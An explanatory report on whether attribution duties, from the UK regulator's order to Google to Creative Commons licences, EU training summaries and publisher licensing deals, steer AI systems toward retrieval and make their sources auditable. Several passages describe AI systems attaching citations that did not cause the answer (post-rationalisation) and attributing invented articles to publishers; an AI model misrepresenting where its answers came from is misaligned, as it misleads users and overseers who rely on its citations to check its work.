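# Do attribution requirements make AI systems more transparent and easier to oversee?

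## What attribution means for an AI system

For an AI system, attribution means linking something the system has produced to its sources. Like a footnote in an essay, it gives credit and lets a reader check the claim. Laws, regulators, licences and contracts increasingly impose attribution duties, which require AI companies to credit the sources of the material their systems use.

Attribution duties clearly benefit publishers and authors, but they might also help people with no stake in credit by making AI systems easier to inspect. Crediting a document is fairly easy if the system fetched it while answering, but very hard if it was one of billions the system absorbed in training. A company under an attribution duty therefore has a reason to build systems that fetch documents, and those systems leave logs that an outsider could inspect. Whether this makes oversight easier depends a good deal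 on how systems that fetch documents, and those that rely on training alone, produce their answers.

### One question, two systems

A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) can answer a simple factual question without consulting any document. If a user asks for the birth date of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, the model can answer from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It computes a probability for each possible next word and produces "April 30, 1916" piece by piece. This is called parametric recall because weights are also known as parameters.

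The record of all this holds only the question, the answer and, if the developer saved them, the probabilities of the words. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's weights do not link back to the training data by default, so they don't help either. Shannon's birth date probably appeared on many training pages, but the record doesn't show whether the model learned it from an encyclopedia, learned it from a forum post or made a lucky guess.

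The other way to answer is retrieval, which means fetching documents while answering and placing them in the model's input. Combining retrieval with a model that writes is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a typical RAG pipeline for their experiments in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, a keyword search found 30 passages, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went into the model's input with the question. The model then wrote an answer with citations.

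For the Shannon question, Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of documentation for developers, contains a worked example of the record that such a system leaves. In order, it holds:

- a line of text in which the model announces a search;
- the query, "claude shannon birth date";
- the result, a Wikipedia article, with its address, its title, the date of its last update and its text in encrypted form;
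- the answer, that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a citation that carries the article's address and title and up to 150 characters of the cited passage.

A retrieval trace is a log of what a system searched for, fetched, ranked and cited for one answer. It provides much more evidence than parametric recall leaves behind, and an outsider can open the article and compare it with the answer. In this example, though, the quoted passage gives the date but ends before any birthplace, so anyone who wants to check Petoskey has to visit the page.

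The trace is also incomplete. Because Anthropic encrypts the page text, a developer who wants to know exactly what the model read must go to the live page, which may have changed since. In newer versions of the tool, the model can write code that filters the results before they reach its input, and the developer can choose to leave those search records out of the response. OpenAI provides a similar log, which shows whether the model ran a search, opened a page or searched within one. A separate field lists every address the model consulted, and that list is often longer than the list of citations the user sees.

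A single product can contain both systems. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a question depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. Shannon's birth date is an established fact, so under that guideline the model could equally have answered from memory and left no trace. Developers can make either choice more likely with a line of instructions.

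### How a citation gets attached

A standard RAG system needs an added mechanism to cite the documents it retrieves, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025). Developers can choose from several such mechanisms, which differ in what they guarantee.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software splits each supplied document into small chunks, usually sentences. While writing, the model emits a short pointer to a chunk, and software replaces the pointer with the exact passage and its location. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks for the colours, the word "green" in the answer comes with a citation to the first sentence, including its character positions. Because software copies the passage from the document, the model cannot invent it, and Anthropic states that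 the feature never cites a document or location that was not supplied. Anthropic does not promise a citation for every claim, and a genuine quotation may still fail to support the sentence it is attached to.

A model can also write the supporting quotation itself, in the same pass as the answer, as the small open-source Pleias-RAG models do. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 post by Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of OpenMined, says that this lets the quotation start and stop anywhere, not just at chunk boundaries. But the system cannot fully guarantee that the quotation matches the source, so somebody has to compare the two.

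A system can also finish the answer first and search for support afterwards. The model recalls Shannon's birth date from its weights, a search turns up a page with that date on it, and the page becomes the footnote. A reader cannot tell this footnote from one that a model wrote while working from the page. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the answer came about. That is a little too sweeping, since *C²-Cite* (2026) describes after-the-fact methods that at least examine how the model produced the answer, tracing sources through internal signals such as its attention patterns.

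Citing sources after writing an answer does well on the usual scores. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing, using one fairly small model for nearly all the methods. On a question-answering benchmark, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards covered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On a fact-checking benchmark, citing while writing scored higher on correctness, 94% to 75%, but covered only 27% of the reference citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. The paper recommends citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That is sensible if the aim is to give readers something to check, but less helpful for learning where the answer came from, because none of these scores measures that. A company that tunes its product to them could end up with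 the method that reveals least about its own system.

### What a citation is evidence of

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the statement, whether or not the model used it. A contributive attribution points to a source that helped cause the model to produce the statement.

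The formal definitions make the difference plain. Let $z$ be a piece of an answer, taken together with its question, and let $s$ be a source. The corroborative test is

$$v_{corr}(z,s) = 1 \text{ if } s \text{ corroborates } z, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where "corroborates" may mean that $s$ contains the same words, or a paraphrase, or something from which $z$ logically follows. The model appears nowhere in this formula. If a different model had given the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

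The contributive test, $v^{M}_{cont}(z,s)$, does mention the model $M$. It gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much $s$ mattered, by comparing $M$ with a counterfactual model trained on all the same data except $s$. Worledge and colleagues use the diameter of the moon as their example. A model answers "3,475 kilometers". Now remove one document from the training data, train again and ask again. If the new model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the new answer no longer backs up the old one. If the new model answers "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same and the document did not contribute. (Most existing methods compare something else, the probability the model assigns to the original answer, and that can shift when the meaning does not.)

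Their definition of contributive attribution covers only training data, but the same reasoning extends to fetched documents. To test whether a fetched page contributed to an output, one can delete it from the input and run the model again. This takes one more run, although testing every passage separately could take hundreds, according to the July Creative Commons post. Testing a training document properly takes far more computation because the model must be retrained without it. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating the effect of removing a training example.

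Wallat and colleagues similarly distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the system retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a system is asked for the capital of Germany, retrieves a document stating that it is Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model took the answer from its weights and then attached a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. This second case is called post-rationalisation, and its output is identical to that of the first. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) puts the rate of post-rationalisation at about one citation in seven for a small open model on Wikipedia-based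 questions.

The Shannon record has the same ambiguity. It proves that the Wikipedia article was in the model's input and supports the date, but not that the model got the date from the article.

One way to attribute an answer is to ask the model where it came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines the model's reply. Four open models answered factual questions with a short document in their input, then reported whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or swapping the document after the answer never changed the report. The researchers then copied the internal state that a model had built up while processing the question and answer into another run with the same question and answer but a different document. Every report matched the copied state. The report therefore depends on something left over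 from the answering process and is more than a guess made after the fact. But the leftover state may reflect only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it, and the researchers do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

### Optimism and caution at Creative Commons

AI attribution directly concerns Creative Commons, a non-profit whose licences let anyone share a work if they credit its creator. In 2026 it published two texts on the subject, four months apart and rather different in tone.

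Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a March brief by Derek Slater, explains why training data is hard to credit. A model learns statistical patterns from its data and does not go back to that data after training. The data are so vast that it is difficult to isolate one item's effect on one output. The same information also often appears in many places, as Shannon's birth date surely does, so no one can easily tell which copy mattered. Even a developer who could find the influential page might not know whom to credit, since a page can combine one person's article with another's comments and a third party's pictures. A news article that the system fetches is far easier to credit, because the answer can link to it. Slater adds that the model still draws on its training when it summarises the article, and the link gives no credit for that. He also warns that onerous or impractical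 requirements can stifle legitimate reuse.

Hardinges and Bejan accept most of this in the July post but reject the conclusion that missing attribution is an inevitable side effect of the technology. They argue that retrieval has already made corroborative attribution practical and that research on contributive attribution is advancing. They expect pressure from regulators, from licensing deals that pay publishers according to use, and from buyers in law, medicine and finance who need an auditable trail for their own compliance. In their view, the design choices that give people control over an AI system's data, such as transparent retrieval logs, also improve attribution. The Creative Commons post concedes, however, that a system could draw on many sources, in training and while answering, and list only one that happens to agree. It also repeats the warning about overly prescriptive rules,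 out of concern for open-source and non-commercial developers.

The disagreement is over how much of the problem is a matter of choice. For fetched documents, the optimists have the stronger case, since the system already holds the address of every page it reads. For training data, Slater's three obstacles remain, and according to the July post itself, estimates of training influence become unreliable as models grow.

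### The hypothesis in three links

The idea that attribution duties make AI systems easier to oversee is a chain of three claims:

1. Attribution duties favour retrieval over parametric recall.
2. Retrieval makes provenance, meaning where a statement in an output came from, auditable.
3. Auditable provenance improves oversight.

Each can fail without the others. For example, retrieval might make auditing much easier even if no requirement ever led a company to adopt it.

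The clearest evidence against the claim that duties favour retrieval would be companies that met their duties without changing their systems, for example by publishing a list of training datasets or attaching citations to finished answers. A rise in retrieval after a new rule proves little on its own, because companies have other reasons to adopt it, such as fresh information and users who expect links. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a company that searches less because of a duty. A rule that applies only to fetched pages encourages this, since a system can avoid the duty by answering from memory.

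The claim that retrieval makes provenance auditable would be weaker if traces omitted documents the model read, or if answers stayed the same when experimenters removed the documents they cited. Some evidence already counts against the claim. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods for working out which supplied passages an answer depends on. The scores became unreliable when the model also held a passage's content in its weights, because a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that most models, given a single document that contradicted their training, followed the document at least 94% of the time. Fetched text therefore usually does steer the answer when it conflicts with what the model learned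 in training, but when they agree, the output cannot show which one the model used.

*From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to answer questions without the retrieved text. On one Wikipedia-based benchmark, the model could produce from memory most of the answers the full system got right, while on two other benchmarks it had no usable knowledge of the answers. A record of what the system retrieved is therefore better evidence of where an answer came from when the fact is recent or obscure than when it is widely known.

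Oversight means that people outside the model, such as users, developers, auditors or regulators, notice its errors or misconduct and can correct them. The claim that auditable provenance improves oversight would fail if reviewers with access to sources caught no more errors than reviewers without it, or if hardly anyone opened the sources. The claim would also be much weaker if the most important failures did not come from any document, as when a model reasons badly from good sources. Wallat and colleagues worry about misplaced trust, and citations could make oversight worse than having none if readers trusted them without checking.

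## What laws and regulators require

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to credit the websites whose content appears in its AI search features, and gave it until 3 December 2026 to comply. The order is a conduct requirement, which the CMA can impose on a company it has designated as having strategic market status. Google has had that status in general search since October 2025. The CMA published its reasons, Google's objections and its own changes since the January draft. These documents show how a regulator handled the difference between pages an AI system fetches and knowledge it gained in training.

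### The order to Google

Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, Google must do four main things:

- let publishers withhold their content from training and from grounding, the CMA's term for using web pages to write or check an answer;
- explain publicly how it uses their content for both;
- give them detailed data on how users engage with their content in AI search features;
- take "reasonable steps" to attribute that content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for users to reach the source, and explain publicly how it does this.

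Anyone who puts content on the web counts as a publisher, and the duties apply to answers that people in the UK see. Google must not rank a publisher's pages lower in ordinary search because the publisher has opted out. Google may consider user experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources when attributing content, which gives it a good deal of discretion.

The opt-outs cover all of Google's generative AI, but the attribution duty covers only the features inside Google Search. These include AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with search results) and AI Mode (a conversational version of search), but not Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google would have to credit a fetched page if AI Mode took Claude Shannon's birth date from it, but not if Gemini did the same.

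### Fetched pages or trained-in knowledge?

The notice does not state whether Google must credit content its models learned from in training, but a literal reading would require it. The duty applies to "Search Content in search generative AI features". Search content is whatever Google's search crawler collects, and the features are defined to include the models that generate the answers. An article that one of these models learned from in training is therefore arguably "in" the feature.

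The rest of the text suggests that the attribution rule does not cover training. The CMA named training and grounding in the rules on opt-outs and explanations, so it knew how to cover training explicitly, but it named neither in the attribution rule. That rule also requires a way to reach the source, which Google could hardly provide for a fact that a model learned from thousands of pages.

The CMA's draft notes referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that identifying such content is inherently difficult, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped this wording in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), because the phrase was ambiguous and such sources were technically challenging to identify.

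The deleted test concerned contributive attribution, meaning which sources had shaped the answer. Corroborative attribution is probably enough to meet the remaining requirements. The CMA still wants users to understand "what sources informed" a response, but the order no longer contains a test for that.

The narrower reading, that Google must credit only content it fetches for an answer, is therefore much more plausible. The CMA also suggests that it may judge how well the duty works by the number and frequency of links in AI answers, which would make little sense as a measure of credit for training data.

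### What an opt-out leaves behind

Publishers use separate controls to refuse grounding and training in Google Search. The grounding control is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, the company will not use an excluded site's pages as input for AI answers in search or link to them in those answers. This setting does not affect training, so a publisher who wants to refuse training needs Google-Extended, an instruction in the file that tells crawlers what they may do with a site.

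Neither switch applies retroactively. Google told the CMA that it could stop adding a publisher's content to the models behind its search features, but that removing content already in them would not be feasible. The CMA accepted this, and its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* confirm that Google does not have to remove that content.

This is awkward for the idea that such rules favour retrieval. Suppose an encyclopedia uses both switches. AI Mode can no longer fetch its article on Shannon or link to it, but the model may still remember his birth date from an earlier round of training. The user could get the same answer with no citation, or with a citation to a different site. (The wider reading of the attribution duty would be odd here too, since it would have Google link to a publisher that had told it not to.)

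The CMA's January draft of the opt-out left out fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Many respondents wanted it included, and some warned that if publishers withdrew their pages from grounding, Google could fine-tune on them instead. The CMA agreed that the opt-out should protect against this and extended it to all training. So at least one regulator has recognised that restricting retrieval alone can lead a company to train on the content instead. However, Google may still acquire opted-out content through open-source datasets whose compilers obtained it legally.

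Within search, a publisher can favour retrieval by allowing grounding and refusing training. Google may then fetch and link to its new articles but not train on them. Google objected to a similar split for its services outside search, calling it "free-riding" because publishers would keep the traffic that grounding brings while withholding the training data that makes the products possible. For those services, the CMA let Google-Extended continue to cover both grounding and training, so a publisher that uses it to keep its work out of training also keeps that work out of Gemini's retrieval.

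The effect of this depends on how many publishers opt out, and opting out can mean losing a lot of traffic. One site opted out as an experiment and estimated that Google's AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026). A single site is weak evidence about the web as a whole, but some respondents had already told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for publishers to opt out of them in practice.

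### What the order lets outsiders see

Google's public explanation of its attribution should cover how it identifies what to credit, how it monitors accuracy and how publishers can find mistakes. Google may leave out commercial information that might significantly harm it if disclosed, provided it tells the CMA what it left out and why. The explanation describes the system in general and doesn't include the retrieval trace behind a particular answer.

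The engagement data are more specific. The CMA expects Google to report, for each publisher:

- impressions, meaning how often its content appeared in an AI feature;
- clicks from those features to its site, with a way to recognise them so that the publisher can judge their quality;
- the click-through rate, or the share of impressions that led to a click.

These figures record what users saw and did. If the system used a page without displaying or crediting it, the publisher would not see that use in the figures.

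Publishers also wanted to know how often and why Google crawls their pages, and asked for a complaints process for misattributed content and an independent audit at the start. The CMA required none of these. It considered a complaints process too onerous because Google indexes billions of sites. It also dropped a draft provision for metrics on factual accuracy, partly because Google's rivals would not have to publish theirs, so nobody could compare them.

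The CMA will see more than the public does. It expects an implementation plan from Google, then compliance reports every six months for the first year and annually after that. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, Google should disclose whether it has audited its compliance and, if so, the methods and results. The CMA can also formally demand information. This should make Google's AI search easier to oversee, but a regulator could require such reports even if the product showed no citations.

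### Did Google meet the deadline?

Google visibly met much of the duty on engagement data shortly before the deadline. In June its new reports showed impressions but not clicks (Search Engine Journal, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). On 2 November it still had nothing to announce about further data (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). It added clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, with two days left (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*).

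Publishers used the figures immediately. Google said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a group of websites and found that most did not, though he warned that his sites were not a fair sample. He could not have made this comparison a week earlier, and the duty to share data made it possible, rather than the duty to cite.

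It is less clear whether Google has met the opt-out requirements. The order requires it to let publishers opt out individual directories by 3 December and single pages by 3 March 2027. Google's setting can already apply to one section of a site, but the company introduced it in June as a test, and its help page describes a rollout to "a subset of website owners". If any UK publisher still lacked the setting on 3 December, Google missed the deadline for directories.

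Outsiders can't easily judge compliance with the attribution duty, because "reasonable steps" is a loose standard. Google told the CMA that the duty was unnecessary because the company already had an incentive to attribute. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published on the day of the order, describes links inside AI answers as an existing feature, recently expanded. AI Overviews and AI Mode were therefore fetching pages and linking to them before the CMA required attribution. The order may improve those links, but it did not cause Google to adopt retrieval.

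### Creative Commons licences

All six Creative Commons licences require attribution. This condition binds far more people than the CMA's order because it applies to anyone who uses a work under one of the licences. Under the current version, a person who shares the work publicly must credit the creator, identify the licence and indicate any changes. They can do so in any reasonable manner, and a link to a page with the information may be enough.

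The condition applies only to sharing that needs permission under copyright law. A company shares material when it publishes a training dataset, but not when it trains a model in private. The licence does not apply at all where an exception such as fair use (the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission) covers the use.

Releasing the model itself is a harder case, because whether that shares the works depends on whether the weights contain copies. In November 2025, in a case the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised were reproductions. The same month, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model that did not store its training pictures was not an infringing copy.

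Whether an output must credit its source depends on what it copies. Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence, but copyright does not protect facts, so the licence does not require a system to credit Wikipedia for Shannon's birth date, whether the system retrieved the article or generated the date from its parameters. The licence may require credit if the system reproduces a paragraph of the article. A system that retrieved the paragraph can give that credit with a link, but one that generated it from its parameters would first have to detect that the text came from Wikipedia.

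Creative Commons revisited its advice in September 2026 in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*. It acknowledges that the original guidance assumed reuse by people, but concludes that the guidance still holds up and has not changed substantially. The licences' attribution condition therefore still depends on copyright, and most factual answers will never trigger it. Creative Commons also concedes that licensing alone cannot address all the problems AI creates for sharing, and is developing CC Signals, a separate framework for people to say how they want AI systems to use their work.

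### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act covers training data, but Article 53 only requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped websites, large providers list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content scraped.

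Such a summary could show that a developer scraped Wikipedia, but not whether the article on Shannon affected a particular answer. Its purpose is to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. It does not cover pages that a model fetches while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

A developer can therefore comply without changing its system, which counts against the claim that attribution duties favour retrieval. The summary has some value for oversight, since a researcher who suspects that a model is biased could look at where its data came from. But it describes datasets, so it cannot help anyone trace an error in one answer. The same article of the Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting publishers' opt-outs from text and data mining. Like the British rules, this restricts what a developer may copy but doesn't require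 a citation.

### Lawsuits over retrieval

Some rules reward retrieval, but publishers are suing over it. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued OpenAI in March 2026 over the use of its articles in both retrieval and training. OpenAI usually argues fair use in copyright cases. Newspapers have sued Brave, which runs its own search index and supplies results to AI developers. Brave itself sued News Corp in March 2025, arguing that a search engine has to copy pages to index them and that this copying is fair use.

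In a similar case, a group of publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over summaries its system wrote from fetched news articles. Cohere argued that the summaries conveyed facts, which anyone may repeat. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also copied their expression. The ruling let the claim go forward without deciding who was right.

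The US Copyright Office had expressed a similar concern in a May 2025 report. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative, a quality that favours fair use, when the system summarises or abridges the works it fetches. By contrast, a federal judge in California held in June 2025 that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, although its collection of pirated copies was not. These few decisions are at different stages, but they suggest that a developer could have a stronger defence for training a model on an article than for fetching and summarising it.

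Citations can also create legal risk. The publishers in the Cohere case also complained that the system attributed invented articles to them, and the judge let that trademark claim proceed too. A system that never names a source avoids this problem. A retrieval trace may also hurt the company that keeps it, because it can show a court exactly which articles the system copied for an answer. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its logs short, or at least private.

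### Where the law pushes

Together, these rules favour neither retrieval nor parametric recall. Retrieval is the easiest way to give credit where the law requires it, but a system that states a fact from memory usually owes no credit. Opt-outs and lawsuits make it harder to fetch pages whose owners object, while older copies stay in the weights. But training is legally risky too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

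To really push developers toward retrieval, a rule would have to put answers without a source at some disadvantage, for instance by requiring a label on them, and none of the duties below does that.

| Duty | Who owes it | Attaches to | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK attribution rule | Google, for AI features in search | Outputs | Retrieval with clear links. If the rule also covers trained-in knowledge, nothing now available |
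| UK explanation rules | Google | Training and outputs | A disclosure document |
| UK engagement data | Google, for AI features in search | Outputs | Figures on impressions and clicks |
| UK opt-outs | Google, for all its generative AI | Future training, and retrieval | Leaving the content out; Google need not remove what models have already learned |
| Creative Commons attribution | Anyone who publicly shares a licensed work in a way that needs permission | Outputs and published datasets that copy the work | Retrieval with a link. For text recalled from the weights, nothing fully reliable |
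| EU training summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Training | A disclosure document |

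## What licensing contracts require and whether they changed AI systems

A contract can require credit where the law does not, because a publisher can make a link a condition of access to its articles. An AI company that agrees must then include the link, even for a bare fact. If attribution duties ever changed how a company built its system, licensing contracts are a likely place to find the evidence, but few outsiders have read one.

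### What outsiders can know

*Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with about 35 publishers and that most agreements in this market are confidential. In *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, three New York copyright lawyers, Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), write that AI licences "routinely" contain rules on attribution and usage reporting. They are well placed to know, but they quote no clauses, so readers can't tell how strict the rules are.

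Other evidence comes from several places, and some of it deserves more trust than the rest:

- The parties' own announcements are fairly reliable about what they promise, since anyone can open ChatGPT and look for the links. They are a poor guide to what they leave out.
- Statements to investors are better on money, because misleading shareholders is illegal. The academic publisher Wiley, for example, told investors about a one-time $23 million sale of book content for training, which Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* quotes. Such statements rarely mention attribution.
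- A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its contracts, but judges often let the parties keep commercial terms sealed, and a settlement ends the process. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.
- Press reports sometimes describe an offer and not a signed contract. Marshall, in *Key questions around OpenAI’s licensing deals with publishers*, lists terms that OpenAI pitched to publishers in 2024 and adds that nobody outside knew whether the existing deals followed them.

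### From training to display

The public terms of OpenAI's first big news licence, signed with the Associated Press (AP) in July 2023, did not mention attribution. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes a joint statement that OpenAI would license part of AP's text archive, dating back to 1985, and AP would use OpenAI's technology. The statement did not mention training either. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor O'Brien interviewed, inferred that OpenAI could use the archive for training and wanted a hedge against losing access through lawsuits. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals in his newsletter Media and the Machine, later listed AP among the publishers that had confirmed training use. That is probably right, but AP's own report of the deal does not establish it.

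OpenAI described its December 2023 deal with the German publisher Axel Springer in *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). ChatGPT would summarise the publisher's articles, including some behind a paywall, with attribution and links to the full text, and the publisher's content would also help train OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, its agreements with Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa Media also covered both uses.

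When the Washington Post signed an agreement with OpenAI in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that ChatGPT would show "summaries, quotes, and links to original reporting", always with clear attribution. The announcement described only how ChatGPT would display the Post's reporting and did not mention training. The Guardian's announcement two months earlier had used similar wording.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that publishers had stopped selling training rights. When Digiday's *Media Briefing* asked OpenAI whether its deals had changed, a spokesperson described the display of linked summaries as "a component of the deals" and added that "post training", the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, improves answers about a publisher's content. The Post's contract may therefore allow some training that the announcement left out.

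Kelly's more recent count also suggests a shift away from training. By September 2026 he had logged 99 deals, and in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) he estimated that roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals emphasised training, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 had included it. The trend is likely real, but this comparison can't show its size because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

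Digiday also asked four media lawyers what the change in wording meant. Aaron Rubin of Gunderson Dettmer said AI companies had already trained on vast amounts of web text and were defending lawsuits over it. He said a court might see continued payments for training data as "an implicit admission" that they should have paid all along. John Monterubio of Loeb & Loeb expected training licences to survive but thought more deals would aim to send traffic to publishers' sites, as search marketing does.

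Rubin's point affects how to read the announcements, because a company worried about its position in court has a reason to emphasize display and avoid mentioning training, whatever its engineers are doing. Neither lawyer suggested that OpenAI had adopted retrieval to satisfy a duty to give credit.

### Why payment follows retrieval

A licensing contract can set a fee for each article an AI system fetches, because the system logs each fetch. Training leaves no similar record for each answer, so there are no individual uses to count and charge for.

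The reported terms fit this difference. Axel Springer's deal has a one-off payment for training and a larger fee under an annual licence, according to a Financial Times report that Kelly cites. The offer Marshall described had a fixed fee for access to archives for training, plus a variable payment based on how much users engaged with the publisher's content in ChatGPT.

Smaller publishers seldom get such deals, and companies have instead built systems that charge for use of their content. Pachal (2026) reports in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that TollBit, a startup whose software runs on more than 7,000 publisher sites, was among the first to charge bots for each page they crawled. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare followed in 2025. In July 2026 it switched to paying publishers only when their content contributes to an answer, with Ceramic.ai and You.com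 as its first partners. In November Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

How a contract measures use affects both what the AI company pays and what it has to record. Pachal cites research by the marketing firm AirOps, covering more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. Suppose a system reads 20 pages and cites three. The company would pay for all 20 under a fee per fetched page, but for only three under a fee per cited page, and it would not have to disclose the other 17. Pachal warns that uncited pages still shape answers, so counting only citations misses part of the use.

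Either meter could also discourage retrieval. The lowest price in a guide by Prebid, an advertising technology group, is $0.001 a page (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At that price, fetching 20 pages for an answer costs two cents, and a service that gave a billion such answers a day would owe $20 million a day. It could avoid the fee by not fetching pages whenever its model could answer without them. A flat annual fee has the opposite effect, because once the company has paid it, another fetch adds no cost. No public evidence yet shows that a company has searched less because of a meter, but a contract meant to encourage retrieval would do better with a flat fee.

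Google is trying a third approach, in which it pays publishers based on its own judgment of what their content contributes. It has been paying roughly 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays when content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Publishers see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it.

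That seems to conflict with Google's objection to the UK regulator that content making a "significant contribution" is inherently difficult to identify. The two positions are compatible if Google's estimate is rough, since a voluntary scheme can run on rough estimates that no outsider checks. But a publisher can't tell whether the payment reflects what the system used. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) explains that the rival schemes from Cloudflare and Microsoft differ from Google's in how they pay, how much control site owners have and what they report. Auditors therefore have no common record to use.

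### Are training and retrieval separate markets?

Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, a US think tank critical of corporate monopolies, object to charging for retrieval alone. Their 2026 report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating ‘Content Cannibalization’*. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch calls training and retrieval "layers of the same value stack", because a model can summarise a fetched article only if it has first learned to write from publishers' text. She argues that charging only for retrieval treats the text used in training as something publishers have already given away.

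She is right about the technology, since a model that had never learned language couldn't use a fetched page. But that doesn't mean anyone can work out one publisher's share. Removing a single newspaper from the training data would probably leave the model writing about as well as before, even if removing all newspapers would seriously damage it. This favours paying publishers as a group, and the report recommends collective bargaining and licences with rates set by law. It also recommends technology that detects when an output relies on a specific source, which is feasible for fetched pages but much harder for training data.

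Radsch's objection is about fair pay, but it also matters for transparency. If AI companies must pay for content they retrieve but not for content their models were trained on, they pay only when they use the method that leaves a record. A payment for training that did not depend on individual answers would compensate for past copying, but companies would still save money by answering without a search.

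### The Swedish music licence

STIM is a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. In September 2025 it announced a licence for AI music services, with Songfox, a Stockholm startup that lets users generate songs, as the first licensee (Desmarais, 2025). The licence requires the AI company to find out which training works influenced the output. It does not require a link, which would have no obvious place in a generated song.

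Under STIM's *License for AI services*, a licensee must use an attribution provider that the licensor has approved. The provider must be able to determine which recordings and works influenced the generated music, and to what extent, and the licensee must pass the analyses to STIM. A company that retrains its model or trains it further needs a new licence. These terms come from STIM's published summary, as the contract is not public.

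STIM's launch announcement calls this technology "mandatory", names the startup Sureel as the preferred provider, and says the technology makes revenues "auditable in real time". The announcement, *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, is on the site of CISAC, the international confederation of such societies.

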